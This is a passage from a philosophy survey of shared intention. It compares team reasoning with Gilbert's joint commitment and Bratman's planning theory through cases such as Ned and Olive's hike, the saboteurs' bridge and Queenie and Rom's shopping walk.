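Knowing that Player 2 is rational does not help her either. Let *p* be the probability she gives to Player 2 choosing High. High is then worth 2*p* to her and Low is worth 1 − *p*, so she should choose High only if *p* is more than one third. But Player 2 is in the same position, and his choice depends on what he expects of her, so neither has a starting point for their reasoning. Player 1 could assume that Player 2 is equally likely to choose either option, which would make High the better choice, but she would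 then be treating him as someone who picks at random. Gold and Sugden find it unsatisfactory to explain such an easy choice by imperfect rationality.

People have no trouble with the game. Gold and Sugden report an experiment by Bardsley and colleagues in which 56 students played two versions with neutral labels. In one version High paid ten times as much as Low, and in the other the ratio was only ten to nine. In each, 54 of the 56 chose High.

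A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" She compares the four combinations in the table, finds that (High, High) is best for the two of them, and does her part in it. She doesn't first have to predict what the other player will do. In Gold and Sugden's basic version, she can reason in this way if it is common knowledge in the group that:

- every member identifies with the group, which means thinking of it as a single agent with a single objective;
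- every member wants the group to achieve that objective as far as possible;
- one combination of actions achieves it better than any other.

She concludes that she should do her part of that combination. If the "group" contains only her, this is ordinary individual reasoning.

Gold and Sugden propose that collective intentions are those people form by team reasoning. Two players who both choose High because each thinks the other is picking at random have individual intentions. The same choices express a collective intention if each player chooses High as their part of what is best for "us". In Hawk-Dove, the first player reasons that demanding everything will get *him* 3 instead of 2, so his intention is not collective. This is the theory's best result, since it separates cooperation from mere equilibrium without adding "cooperation" to the definition. The theory also excludes Searle's deluded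 car-pusher, because he can't share common knowledge with a stranger who doesn't exist.

Under the proposal, how an intention was formed settles whether it is shared, which seems too strict. Suppose that the hostile neighbours agreed to rebuild their wall after each had reasoned only about his own property. They would share an intention by most people's standards, and by Gilbert's and Bratman's. Gold and Sugden themselves suggest that Bratman's shared intentions commit people to an activity in general terms, and that people then use team reasoning to work out how to carry it out. Hakli and Mäkelä similarly want to combine the two theories, because planning covers long projects that choosing the next action does not.

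Team reasoning also depends heavily on people identifying with the group, and Gold and Sugden don't defend one account of how they come to do this. Bacharach treats it as a matter of framing, in which some situations prompt people to think in terms of "we", while others have argued that morality requires it. People might also come to identify with a group by publicly committing themselves, as in Gilbert's theory. Team reasoning is therefore compatible with joint commitment but doesn't require it.

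### When a partner may defect

Unlike Hi-Lo, the Prisoner's Dilemma gives each player a motive to let the other down. *On Acting Because of a Joint Commitment* (Tossut 2015) compares Bacharach with Gilbert using a version in which two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −3. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. A team reasoner adds up the two players' payoffs, finds that the total is highest when both cooperate (4, against 2 if both defect and 0 if only one does), and cooperates. Gold and Sugden cite a review of experiments in which 40 to 50 per cent of people typically cooperated in anonymous games played once for money. Bacharach explains the split by supposing that only some players think of the game as a problem for "us".

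A team reasoner may not know whether her partner is one too. Bacharach argues that she should choose the policy that would be best for the pair, given how likely each player is to follow it. Let *q* be the probability that a player thinks as "we", independently of the other, and suppose that anyone who doesn't will defect. With Tossut's payoffs, a policy of cooperating gains the pair 2 points over mutual defection if both players follow it (probability *q*²) and loses them 2 points if only one does (probability 2*q*(1 − *q*)). So cooperating is the better policy only if *q* is more than two thirds. In versions of the game where even one cooperator raises the total, a team reasoner should cooperate however unlikely her partner is to do so. Sugden avoids this result by requiring assurance, so that on his account a team reasoner has no reason to do her part unless she has reason to believe that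 the others reason the same way.

On Gilbert's theory, by contrast, even if Gina is fairly sure that Harry will defect and go to the cinema, she can know what the two of them are committed to without estimating how likely he is to think in terms of "we".

Tossut's own argument concerns a player who asks his partner for permission to defect. She interprets joint commitment as Bacharach interprets group identification, so only the group's payoff matters, not personal preferences. A player who reasons for the group has no reason to ask, because the group does best if both cooperate. A player who reasons for himself should defect without warning, while his partner still cooperates. The partner should refuse the request whether she reasons for the group or for herself, and if she reasons for herself, she should then defect. Tossut concludes that it is never rational to ask for a release from a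 joint commitment or to grant one, although Gilbert treats such a release as the proper way out.

That would be a serious problem if Gilbert thought that joint commitment eliminated personal preferences. Tossut cites earlier passages that suggest something like this, but also Gilbert's 2013 statement that jointly committed people keep their inclinations and their own judgment. Tossut thinks Gilbert cannot consistently add inclinations to her account, because either each person is again maximising a personal payoff, or the group's payoff must take account of how the members fare individually, which Tossut thinks conflicts with Gilbert's holism.

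A simpler possibility is that people keep their own preferences and can ask for or grant a release because of them, as Harry and Gina did. Neither had to be maximising anything for the pair. Tossut's argument does show that Gilbert should not equate being jointly committed with Bacharach's complete change of perspective.

### Where the accounts put the "we"

These theories can be compared by what each takes to be collective: the content of people's intentions, their attitude, the reasoning behind it, or the subject who has it. A separate question is whether sharing an intention, as the theory describes it, is enough to give people obligations to one another.

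| Account | What is collective | Are there obligations simply because people share an intention? |
|---|---|---|
| Tuomela and Miller | Content: a part in a joint action | No |
| Seumas Miller | Content: an end that all pursue | No |
| Bratman | Content: "that we go", with interlocking plans | No, though moral obligations are common |
| Searle | Attitude: "we intend" | No |
| Tuomela, later theory | Attitude: held in the we-mode | Collective commitment is part of the account |
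| Gold and Sugden | Reasoning: "what should we do?" | No, unless people identify with the group by committing themselves |
| Gilbert | Subject: the people jointly committed | Yes |

Some of these classifications are disputable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups Tuomela and Miller's 1988 theory with those that make the attitude collective, because Tuomela and Miller call the result a we-intention. But the only intention their theory requires is an ordinary one to do one's part, so the intention is special because of what it is about.

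On Gilbert's theory, walking together always involves rights and duties. Searle, by contrast, lists "Sally and Bill are walking together down the street" among facts that may be social but, unlike owning property or being someone's friend, do not typically involve rights or duties.

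## Whether a group can intend what none of its members intends

Most individualist theories require each person who shares an intention to have a matching attitude of their own. For example, Nora must intend that they go to Boston, and Jones must intend to stir the sauce. Gilbert thinks that two people can share an intention to do something even if neither of them intends it, and that any adequate theory must allow for this. She calls this requirement the disjunction criterion because it separates shared intentions from personal ones.

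### Ned and Olive on the hill

Gilbert argues from a story told afterwards by Olive, who had planned with Ned to hike to the top of a hill. Early in the climb, Ned realised that the whole hike would be too much for him and decided to go only halfway. He thought it best not to tell Olive until they had got at least that far. Before they did, they met Pam, who asked how far they intended to go. Olive said that their intention was to hike to the top, "as indeed it was". She adds that by this time she too had decided not to go all the way, and had not yet told Ned.

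With its unstated premises filled in, the argument runs:

1. Olive's report is consistent. She can say without contradiction that their intention was to reach the top and that neither of them still intended to.
2. She uses "our intention" in the ordinary collective sense, as Ben did when he said that he and Celia were going shopping.
3. If a report in that sense is consistent, the situation it describes is possible.
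4. So two people can share an intention that neither of them personally has.

Gilbert applies the conclusion to every personal intention aimed specifically at fulfilling the shared one, including an intention to do one's part in reaching the top and Bratman's "I intend that we reach the top". Ned can still have other intentions, such as to keep pace with Olive for the first half.

Bratman rejects Olive's claim "as indeed it was". Michael and Butterfill (2022), in *Intuitions about Joint Commitment*, quote his reply that "once Ned has changed his mind they no longer have a shared intention", and say that they have no stable intuitions of their own about such cases. When they gave the story to people recruited online, most of them presumably not philosophers, the participants tended to disagree with Olive.

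If Bratman is right, perhaps Olive's report sounds natural because she and Ned still share an intention to take a shorter walk. Schönherr (2018), in *Lucky joint action*, describes two people who travel together from Baltimore to Philadelphia. One intends that they go on to New York and the other that they go on to Ocean City, and each wrongly believes that they have the same destination in mind. Schönherr thinks that they go to Philadelphia jointly, although either would have travelled separately had they known the truth. Ned and Olive both plausibly intend that they walk to the halfway point, so they too could be acting together that far. This would explain why they still seem to be on a walk together when they meet Pam. It would not make Olive's answer true, because she told Pam that they intended to reach the top.

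### Agreements that people may not mean to keep

Gilbert's other argument starts from agreements such as Gina and Harry's, which she thinks are enough for a shared intention. Bratman had objected that an agreement cannot create a shared intention by itself, because people do not always intend to do what they have agreed to do. Gilbert accepts his observation and draws the opposite conclusion from it. The following three claims cannot all be true:

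- A suitable agreement is enough for a shared intention.
- An agreement does not guarantee that the parties personally intend to keep it.
- A shared intention requires matching personal intentions.

Gilbert and Bratman both accept that people can agree to do something together without each personally intending to do it. Gilbert concludes that a shared intention does not require matching personal intentions, while Bratman concludes that an agreement is not enough for a shared intention.

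Gilbert supports her choice by appealing to the firm intuition that people who make an agreement are immediately entitled to say "we intend". But being entitled to say something does not make it true. If Harry tells Gina that he will return her book on Friday, she can properly tell others that he intends to, and she will be wrong if he was lying. She may likewise be entitled to say "we intend to go to the library" only because people usually mean to do what they agree to do. Suppose Harry changed his mind a minute after agreeing to go, and Gina found out that evening. She could protest, "But we were going to the library!", which would favour Gilbert's view. She could equally well say, "I thought we were going to the library", which would not favour it.

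If Gilbert is right, no theory that requires matching personal intentions can give necessary conditions for shared intention. This would refute Ludwig's analysis of "we intend to sing", for example, because it requires each singer to intend that they sing together. Bratman's account is less threatened, since he now claims only that his conditions are sufficient. Gilbert acknowledges that the disjunction criterion leaves open whether some structure of personal intentions is sufficient, and she relies on her other two criteria to argue that none is.

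Ned and Olive would be a counterexample even to a principle that required matching intentions only of most members, however "most" is defined, because neither of them has the intention. Roelofs, in *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups*, formulates the principle that when people jointly intend something, all or most of them individually intend it, and allows that "most" might mean 51 per cent or even less. That principle could still hold for a large hiking party in which a few members secretly changed their minds.

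### The saboteurs' bridge

In *Shared Intention Is Not Joint Commitment* (2018), Kopec and Miller (the Seumas Miller who devised the chocolate machine) describe a group that resembles Ned and Olive but seems to call for the opposite verdict. During a war, a government asks for volunteers to build a strategically important bridge. All the volunteers are conscientious objectors who privately intend to thwart the war effort. They publicly agree to build the bridge as a team, and to an observer they seem to work well together. But now and then one of them loses a crucial piece of equipment or mixes some concrete wrongly, and they never finish the bridge. The official overseeing the project works out what they are doing. When her angry superior asks about the delay, she could answer that the volunteers don't really share any intention to build the bridge. Kopec and Miller find this answer obviously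 true.

The volunteers seem to have openly expressed their readiness, as Gilbert's account of joint commitment requires. If they are jointly committed to building the bridge but do not share an intention to build it, joint commitment is not sufficient for shared intention. Gilbert cannot reply that joint commitment to building the bridge requires each person to intend to build it, since she uses Ned and Olive to argue that a joint commitment can exist without the matching personal intentions.

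Gilbert could reply instead that the volunteers were never really ready to commit themselves. On her account, if they only pretended to accept a commitment, there never was one. But a saboteur who needs to get onto the building site might accept the commitment in order to be let in. Like someone who agrees under threat, a saboteur who would rather be committed than kept off the site would count as ready in Gilbert's sense.

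Kopec and Miller consider a stricter form of this reply, on which people are ready to commit to building the bridge only if they personally intend to build it. They object that Gilbert's theory would then depend on personal intentions, though only at the start. They see no reason why such intentions should matter so much in setting up a shared intention and so little in maintaining it.

This objection is not very strong. Gilbert can reply that being ready to be bound is different from intending to perform. A company can sign a delivery contract and accept that it is bound, while already planning to pay damages instead of delivering. Commitments also commonly need a real act of will at the start but not later. Someone who sincerely promised on Monday to help a friend move house is still bound on Friday, even if they now want to stay at home.

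Kopec and Miller's revised version of the case is much harder for Gilbert to answer. The volunteers sincerely intend to build the bridge when they sign up, but they later learn that the war is unjust, become conscientious objectors and start the sabotage. They were all ready when they committed themselves, and none has since asked to be released, so Gilbert has to say that they are still jointly committed and still share the intention to build the bridge. Kopec and Miller think the official's answer would still be obviously true.

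The saboteurs work against their declared goal, whereas Ned and Olive have only decided to stop short of theirs. Gilbert does not rely on this difference. *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, which appeared four years after the bridge case and does not discuss it, gives an example in which two people plan to defeat their own goal. Marta and José have agreed to walk to the bank together and are on their way. Marta secretly intends to start a nasty quarrel about halfway there so that they will give up. José has the same aim and plans to complain that his knee is acting up. Gilbert thinks it possible that getting to the bank is still their collective goal. Presumably she would say that the revised saboteurs still share an intention to build the bridge, and that each of them is betraying it.

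### What a goal explains when nobody pursues it

Bratman objects to the case of Marta and José on the grounds that a shared intention should help to explain how people coordinate. He supposes that both were insincere when they agreed, and that each explicitly intends not to continue the walk. So neither intends that they walk to the bank, and their actual intentions would explain a failure to coordinate. The same objection applies if they agreed sincerely but changed their minds on the way, since they would be just as unlikely to arrive. Bratman grants that the agreement may have created obligations, and that each may be open to criticism for ignoring them. But he thinks Gilbert is wrong to infer a collective goal from those obligations, because such a goal does not in general directly explain action as an intention does.

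Gilbert can answer with the claim behind her Bastille example, that a collective goal can make sense of a member's action without a matching personal goal. She calls this motivational sufficiency. *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* traces the motivation to the constraint that the joint commitment places on Marta and to what she owes José, who could rebuke her for stopping. So she might go on past the halfway point simply because they are walking to the bank. Gilbert accepts that contrary personal goals make the two less likely to get there, but thinks the collective goal may still prevail.

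José's plan gives Gilbert some support. If only his wish not to go to the bank mattered, he could just turn round. Gilbert notes that people who say they cannot go on usually don't have to ask for the others' agreement, whether or not they are telling the truth. This would explain why José plans to blame his knee, so the joint commitment seems to influence even his attempt to escape it.

Bratman could reply that José invents the excuse because he *believes* Marta could hold him to the walk, and that he would invent it even if this belief were mistaken. Bratman also allows that people who recognise an obligation may form the intentions needed to fulfil it. If Marta and José did reach the bank because each felt bound to go, each would probably have come to intend to keep walking. The joint commitment would then have had its effect through their individual attitudes.

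Rachar (2021) reports in *Quasi-Psychologism about Collective Intention* that many philosophers think views like Gilbert's cannot explain how people end up doing anything, because they posit no definite relation between collective and individual intentions. This objection is too strong as it stands. Gilbert expects members to have personal intentions, such as Will's intention to start the car, and denies only that anyone must intend the shared goal itself. A person can run errands for a project without caring whether it succeeds. But when the members' personal intentions all work against the goal, as with the revised saboteurs, the commitment can explain little more than why they keep up appearances.

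Gilbert also uses Bratman's own test against him. He proposed to identify shared intention with whatever coordinates people as shared intention does when it functions properly, and she argues that joint commitment coordinates them better because it is more stable. A defender of Gilbert could add that, because the test concerns *proper* functioning, Marta and José's shared intention might still exist and merely be malfunctioning, just as a heart that has stopped pumping is still a heart.

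The comparison probably cannot be taken so far. If Sophia decided to have lunch at Cafe Rosso and then did everything she could to avoid the place, one would conclude that she no longer intended to eat there. Gilbert can say that this is because Sophia can cancel her decision by changing her mind, so her behaviour would be evidence that she had done so, whereas Marta and José cannot cancel theirs separately. But this answer assumes that one person's change of mind does not end a shared intention, which Bratman denies. Gilbert's case for disjunction therefore depends heavily on her concurrence criterion, unless one simply shares her intuition about Olive.

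### Which kind of shared intention?

The disagreement is easier to understand if "our intention" can mean either a standing plan that people can hold one another to or a state that explains what they do.

If "intention" means a standing plan, Olive told Pam the truth. The saboteurs in the revised story also still have the intention to build the bridge, and one who caught another spoiling the concrete could object, "We're supposed to be building a bridge." If "intention" means a state that explains action, Olive's answer was false and the official's was true. The stories encourage different readings, since Olive begins by saying "Our plan was", whereas the official has to explain to her superior why the bridge is late. Olive's answer would have seemed misleading if Pam had wanted to know whether to wait for them at the top. If the superior had asked only what the volunteers had undertaken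 to do, the official could have said that they were there to build a bridge.

Roelofs is tempted by Gilbert's verdict on such cases but decides against it, because the joint intention seems to remain mainly in the sense that the two people's commitment to each other still binds them. That seems the most plausible diagnosis. Gilbert would resist it, since motivational sufficiency implies that a plan people can hold one another to also explains what they do. Such a plan sometimes does, as José's excuse suggests, but it explains much less than intentions normally do when all the parties are secretly working against it. Kopec and Miller's verdict is therefore better if shared intention is supposed to explain action.

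People who accept that verdict still have to say what, if anything, Ned and Olive owe each other after both have changed their minds. Suppose Ned ought at least to tell Olive before he turns back. Rachar points out that a duty of this kind takes effect only once someone has stopped intending to take part. If shared intentions consist of personal ones, the shared intention has ended by then, so it cannot be the source of the duty. Bratman would have to explain the duty in another way, for instance by the expectations Ned has encouraged Olive to form.

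## What people who act together owe one another

On Gilbert's theory, Ned owes Olive more than a warning, because sharing an intention is enough to give each of them a claim on the other's cooperation, regardless of what expectations they have encouraged. Gilbert's main evidence is a story about a shopping trip.

In an example of Gilbert's, Queenie and Rom are walking several miles to a nearby town to do some shopping, and they have to keep up a certain pace to get there in time. About halfway, Queenie slows down. "Can you hurry up a bit?" says Rom, in mild rebuke, and she apologises and walks faster. Later she stops and says she is not going any further. Gilbert expects Rom to be taken aback and to think something like "You can't just decide to stop here, not just like that!" If he had to explain why, he might add that they are on their way to the shops. He would have reacted differently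 if she had asked whether he minded.

Gilbert draws two requirements from the story. Under the concurrence criterion, no party can change a shared intention, cancel it or leave it without fault unless the others agree or the parties have a special understanding. Under the obligation criterion, each party owes it to each of the others to act in ways that fit the intention. She adds that the parties must understand both points as part of what sharing an intention is. Her evidence for this is Rom's explanation of his complaint. He says only that they are on their way to the shops, and doesn't mention a promise or the trouble he has gone to. Gilbert thinks his explanation is complete.

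Queenie can still stop, of course. Gilbert's claim is that her decision alone cannot make stopping faultless.

### Two arguments against reduction

The concurrence criterion leads to an argument that shared intentions cannot consist of personal ones:

1. A person can cancel a personal intention, or alter its details, simply by changing their mind.
2. So if a shared intention consisted of personal intentions, any party could end or alter it in that way.
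3. But no party can release themselves from a shared intention simply by changing their mind.
4. So no structure of personal intentions is enough for a shared intention.

The second step holds even for Bratman's interlocking intentions, since the structure collapses when either Nora or Paul has a change of mind.

An individualist therefore has to reject the third step. Bratman can say that Queenie ended the shared intention when she changed her mind, and that if she did anything wrong, it was going back on an assurance or wasting Rom's afternoon. Rom's explanation does not rule this out. Someone who bangs on a neighbour's wall and shouts "I'm trying to sleep!" has also explained the complaint completely by ordinary standards. But trying to sleep doesn't consist of obligations, and it obligates the neighbour only because of a further norm about noise. "We're on our way to the shops" may similarly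 depend on a norm that Queenie and Rom take for granted.

The argument from obligation is similar. Queenie's personal intention to go shopping gives her a reason to keep walking, but she does not owe it to anyone else to do so. If sharing the intention with Rom does make her owe it to him, then a shared intention must involve something besides personal intentions. This inference is less secure than the first, because a structure can have consequences that none of its parts has alone. People who meet Bratman's conditions know of each other's intentions and usually rely on them, and this might be enough to create obligations. Gilbert has to show that these obligations would be of the wrong kind.

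### What it is to owe someone an action

In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, José stops abruptly while he and Marta are walking to the bank. Gilbert describes their relation in five ways, which she takes to be equivalent. Marta has the standing to demand that he keep walking and to rebuke him if he doesn't. José has an obligation to Marta to keep walking, he owes it to her, and she has a right against him that he do it. A bystander who saw him stop would not obviously have any such standing. Philosophers call José's obligation "directed" because he has it to a particular person.

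A demand in this sense requires authority. A robber with a gun can say "Hand over your money!" and will probably get it, but he has no authority to demand it. Gilbert follows Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, in holding that to demand something with authority is to demand it *as one's own*. If Rom can demand that Queenie keep walking, then in some sense he already owns her next steps, and she owes them to him until she takes them. People also use "owe" more loosely. Someone who says "I owe him a favour" may not think that he has a right to one.

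Having the standing to rebuke someone doesn't mean that doing so would be justified. Suppose Queenie is so sensitive to criticism that a rebuke would cause a grave physical crisis. It would then usually be wrong for Rom to rebuke her, but only because of her health, and he would still have the standing to rebuke her for her pace.

Most theorists of rights think of a duty to someone as an ordinary duty with something added, such as that person's interest in its performance or power to waive it. Kamm (2021), in *A Note on Margaret Gilbert's Rights and Demands*, raised concerns about how Gilbert relates such duties to the standing to make demands. Gilbert (2025), in *Rights and Demands*, replied that she does not begin with an ordinary duty. In her sense of a duty to someone, Queenie's duty to Rom and his standing to demand its performance are the same relation described in two ways. She cites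 a comparison with a slope, which goes up when seen from one end and down from the other.

Directed obligations are therefore less like ordinary duties than the word "obligation" suggests. Gilbert's *Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency* denies that they are requirements. The joint commitment gives Queenie a reason to keep walking, but saying that she *owes* it to Rom concerns his authority and does not settle what she should do, all things considered.

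### Does making a commitment together give each party a claim?

Gilbert argues that this authority exists because Queenie and Rom together imposed the commitment on each other. By doing so, she says, they have together "put their dibs" on the actions that will fulfil it. Rom can therefore demand those actions as one of their two owners.

Co-ownership fits the concurrence criterion well. If a third person had joined them, Rom could not have released Queenie by himself, just as one of three owners cannot give away what belongs to all of them. If she had made a separate promise to each companion, each could have released her from the promise made to him.

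It is harder to see why imposing a constraint should make anyone the owner of the actions that satisfy it. Alonso (2016), in *A Dual Aspect Theory of Shared Intention*, complains that Gilbert traces the obligations to the "jointness" of the commitment without explaining how jointness creates them. He mainly discusses her earlier essays, and joint authorship is her fuller answer. But ownership may add little to joint authorship. *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* concedes that Feinberg's idea is not very helpful on its own, and bases Marta's standing on the fact that she helped determine how she and José ought to behave. That is plausible without appealing to ownership, because a person who has helped settle what José ought to do, with his participation, is not a mere bystander when he fails to do it.

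Sreenivasan (2019), in a review of Gilbert's book *Rights and Demands*, doubts that having the standing to demand an action always goes with being owed it. When he was a toddler in Germany, strangers in a park used to correct his mother on how to bring up her children. They thought they had the standing to demand that she do her duty as a mother, but presumably didn't think she owed it to them. John Locke held that in a state of nature anyone may enforce the repayment of a debt, though the debtor owes the money only to the lender. Sreenivasan's point is that even if the strangers and Locke's enforcers had this standing, it would not follow that anyone owed them anything. Gilbert could answer that Rom's authority is different because he helped to create the constraint, whereas the strangers only wanted to enforce one. She would then have to accept that standing to demand is not, in general,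 the same as having a right.

Sreenivasan does accept that joint commitment is a plausible source of standing, if people can will obligations into existence. David Hume doubted that they could do so by promising. Gilbert replies that Hume had moral obligations in mind and that the obligations she describes are not moral, but Sreenivasan wishes she had explained why that matters.

Gilbert also conjectures that joint commitment is the *only* source of the standing to demand. If so, any account that satisfied the obligation criterion would have to include it. Property looks like a counterexample, since a landowner has the standing to demand that anyone stay off the land but has not made a joint commitment with everyone. In *Chloe and Fern, Cam and Donna*, Watson (2023) also rejects the conjecture, and doubts that joint commitments always create rights to make demands. That doubt is more serious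 for Gilbert's account of shared intention, because she could give up the conjecture and still hold that Queenie owes it to Rom to keep walking.

### Singers, tennis players and criminals

Bratman tries to refute the obligation criterion with cases in which people seem to share an intention but owe each other nothing. In the earliest case, two people value singing duets together, but both clearly understand that neither is making a promise, and each publicly reserves the right to change her mind. In a later version, the singers are fans of Ayn Rand, the novelist who championed self-interest, and each declares "no obligations". Bratman mentions Daniel Markovits's comparison with employment at will, an arrangement in American law that lets either side end the job at any time.

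Gilbert accepts that the singers share an intention. She suggests that they also have a side-agreement that each may proceed *as if* they had no obligations. This reply is awkward because people who can create an obligation together can presumably waive it together, which would leave no obligation to ignore. It would be simpler to give the obligation criterion the same exception for special understandings that the concurrence criterion already has. The comparison with employment also suggests a better defence. An employee who may quit at any moment still has to do the work until she quits. Similarly, a singer who is free to stop may owe her partner the right notes for as long as she claims they are singing together. Reserving the right to leave does not cancel that obligation, though a declaration of "no obligations" could.

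In the next case, one person threatens to blow up another's house unless he agrees to play tennis the following day, and the victim agrees, sincerely intending to set up the game. Bratman thinks the two may share an intention, but that the person who made the threat is not entitled to the game. Gilbert replies that the victim does owe it to the person who threatened him to play, but may reasonably decide not to turn up, and may also think it would be wrong for the other person to rebuke him.

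Gilbert's view that a coerced agreement can give someone standing to make demands is hard to accept. On her account, a robber who says "Hand over your money!" has no standing to demand it. But if he says instead, "We're going to empty your safe together, all right?", and his terrified victim says yes and means it, he gains the standing he lacked, though all he has done is extend the threat. Gilbert can say that this standing is worth very little, since he should not use it and the victim need not comply. Even so, most people would probably deny that he has any.

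Gilbert treats shared wrongdoing in the same way. If Ulrich and Vance share an intention to do something evil, each owes it to the other to do his part, though neither should do it. *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* explains that because they made the commitment together, each can still demand that the other do his part, but neither should make such a demand or give in to one. Some wrongdoers will do their parts anyway, to avoid a rebuke or because they don't want to let the others down.

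Bratman gives the example of people carrying out ethnic cleansing together. One participant might insist that his partner may not leave without his permission, but Bratman calls such claims "bluff", a word he takes from Bernard Williams. The claim that the partner really owes him this is substantive and needs a defensible principle behind it. Gilbert suggests that Bratman may be right about one kind of entitlement but have overlooked another. In her account, moral complaints do not come from the joint commitment. If five people hunt a stag together and one of them gets no meat, the complaint that this is unfair is a moral one.

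Gilbert's distinction protects the theory from moral objections, but it doesn't answer the demand for a principle, because that demand applies to any kind of obligation. To answer it, she has to rely on joint authorship again. A criminal whose accomplice deserts him may feel betrayed, while an onlooker would not, and this is some evidence for her view. Bratman can reply that the deserted criminal has reason to be surprised, but that disappointing an expectation is different from violating an entitlement.

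### Brief encounters

Bratman's companions who meet by accident and soon part resemble a pair in one of Gilbert's examples. Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue and they walk along as they talk. They understand that they are walking together for as long as it suits them both, so Patty can stop whenever she likes. Gilbert notices that Patty might need Fred's agreement to stay with him longer. When she hears that he is going to Central Park and says that she will go there too, he says "O-kay", perhaps a little uneasily. His reaction supports Gilbert's description because it suggests that they had an understanding about how far they were going together, and that Patty has proposed to change it.

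Bratman's other example of this kind is an audience that applauds an outstanding performance more or less spontaneously. Kopec and Miller suggest that Gilbert could deny that the audience is acting together in the relevant sense. They compare applauding together to eating a pile of crawfish together, and contrast both with singing a duet. Gilbert can therefore answer small cases either by finding a background understanding or by denying that the people are acting together. Kopec and Miller devised a case for which they think neither answer works.

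In the case, a supermarket manager stops two strangers for a promotion. Each will win a $500 gift certificate if they bring crushed peanuts, maraschino cherries, whipped cream and vanilla ice cream to checkout five within twenty seconds of a buzzer. The peanuts and cherries are on one side of the shop and the cream and ice cream on the other, so they will obviously have to split up. The buzzer sounds before they can discuss it. Each sprints to the nearer side, glancing back to check that the other is doing the same, and they get everything to the checkout in time.

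Kopec and Miller argue that the shoppers acted jointly and so shared an intention, since everyone in the debate accepts that joint action requires one. But neither had made a commitment to the other. If one of them had given up and started on her usual shopping, the other would have had no standing to rebuke her. They conclude that people can share an intention without a joint commitment.

Kopec and Miller expect Gilbert to insist that a rebuke would be justified. They answer that the abandoned shopper might be irritated without being justified in a rebuke, which becomes clearer if the two are enemies. If a rebuke still seems right, this may be because people ought to help strangers when doing so is almost no trouble. They therefore replace the certificate with congratulations over the loudspeaker, and think it obvious that a rebuke would then be unjustified.

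Changing the prize is a good way to remove the moral distraction. But Kopec and Miller ask whether a rebuke would be *justified*, and Gilbert's theory requires only that the shopper have the standing to make one. Gilbert also has a better reply than the one they expect. Joint commitment doesn't require words or much time, as Isaac showed when he ran to help Maria with her suitcase. The shoppers' glances, as they run in opposite directions, could express their readiness to work together. A shopper who ignores the buzzer has committed herself to nothing, but if she exchanges the glance, runs for the ice cream and then stops to read cereal packets, it is more natural to say that she has let the other down.

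Without the glances, the case would be closer to the chocolate machine in Miller's review, and Gilbert could deny that the shoppers act together. That denial would be less plausible than it was for strangers in locked rooms, because the shoppers have been given one task and can see each other. The case shows that an explicit agreement is unnecessary, which Gilbert already accepts, but it shows less clearly that the shoppers have no joint commitment. Philosophers' intuitions about such cases differ, and Gomez-Lavin and Rachar's *Response to Löhr* defends using experiments to study them.

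### Can assurance explain the obligations?

To explain the obligations that usually accompany shared intentions, Bratman draws on a principle that the moral philosopher Thomas Scanlon proposed to explain why people should keep promises. Scanlon's Principle F applies when:

- Queenie voluntarily and intentionally leads Rom to expect that she will do something unless he consents to her not doing it;
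- she knows that he wants to be assured of this;
- she acts in order to assure him, and has good reason to think that she has succeeded;
- all this is open between them, so that he knows what she believes and intends, and she intends him to know it.

Queenie must then do it unless Rom consents to her not doing it or she has some special justification. The principle suits Bratman's purpose because it gives Rom a say in whether Queenie may stop, as the concurrence criterion does, without treating this as part of what a shared intention is.

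Gilbert objects first that assurances and expectations are "downstream" of the shared intention, whereas the obligations seem to belong to the intention itself. This objection has force only for someone who thinks Rom's explanation was complete without a background norm. Her second objection is that Principle F shows only that Queenie is morally required to keep going, not that Rom has a claim to her company and can demand it as his.

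The clause about consent doesn't settle the second point. A visitor may have to stay out of a hospital ward unless the nurse on duty says otherwise, without owing it to the nurse. But Rom's position differs from the nurse's, because his own interest in being assured justifies the duty. Sreenivasan makes a similar point in defence of Joseph Raz, who bases rights on interests. If someone's interest is important enough to justify imposing a duty on another person, it should also justify letting the first person demand that the duty be performed, since that is easier to justify. Gilbert's second objection is therefore not decisive.

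In *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments*, Roth (2004) gives more specific reasons to doubt that Principle F covers every case. People who know each other well may already have the relevant expectations, so nobody has to create them. They may also trust each other enough that nobody wants an assurance or tries to give one. Bratman concedes that the principle doesn't apply when nobody has deliberately created an expectation.

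Roth adds that something can still be wrong between partners after one consents to the other's change of plan. Suppose two people are painting a house, and one insists on going out for special new brushes. The other knows the brushes won't work as well and the shop will be closed, but gives in so that his partner will find this out for himself. By Principle F, his consent has released his partner from carrying on as planned. Yet their plans for getting the house painted now conflict, which Roth counts as a failure in acting together.

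### Commitments that one person can leave

Roth agrees with Gilbert that people who act together have commitments to each other, which he calls "contralateral". If Bob and Sue are walking together and Bob gets too far ahead, a passer-by might criticise him, but Sue's criticism is part of carrying out the walk. But Roth thinks Gilbert makes these commitments too hard to leave. He describes a spectrum of views. At one end, any change of mind releases a person, and at the other, everyone else must consent. In between, a person may be entitled by default to withdraw or change the plan, though the others can challenge the decision. Roth allows some withdrawal without consent, and thinks a weaker reason can justify it than would justify breaking a promise.

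Roth's explanation of contralateral commitments starts from individual planning. Someone who decides on Monday to go to a meeting on Friday can act on that decision when the day comes, without deciding again. He thinks people can act on someone else's intention in the same direct way. Sue says "Let's go for a walk", and Bob goes along without making a separate decision of his own. Her intention has settled what he will do, so if he doesn't follow it, he lets her down, much as he would let himself down by failing to act on his own intention. Sue is committed to Bob too. He is entitled to treat her conclusion that they will walk as settled, and she would undermine that conclusion if she lagged far behind.

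The account can seem to put Sue in charge. Roth replies that Bob may have had the same authority, and that Sue may have spoken first only by chance. A harder question is where either of them gets the authority to settle what the other will do. Bob may grant it to Sue, perhaps implicitly, but then his assent starts to resemble the readiness that Gilbert requires. Or social beings may have such authority naturally, as when a stranger at an accident tells someone to call an ambulance. Roth does not choose between these explanations.

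Alonso stays closer to Bratman. He thinks shared intention has a psychological aspect, which explains how people coordinate, and a normative aspect, which explains why they normally have obligations. When two people share an intention to dance the tango, each intends that they dance and each *relies* on the other to intend it and do his or her part. To rely on something is to plan and act on it, which a person can do without believing it. For example, someone might buy tickets for the dance and plan the evening around a partner who hasn't replied because they are too indecisive.

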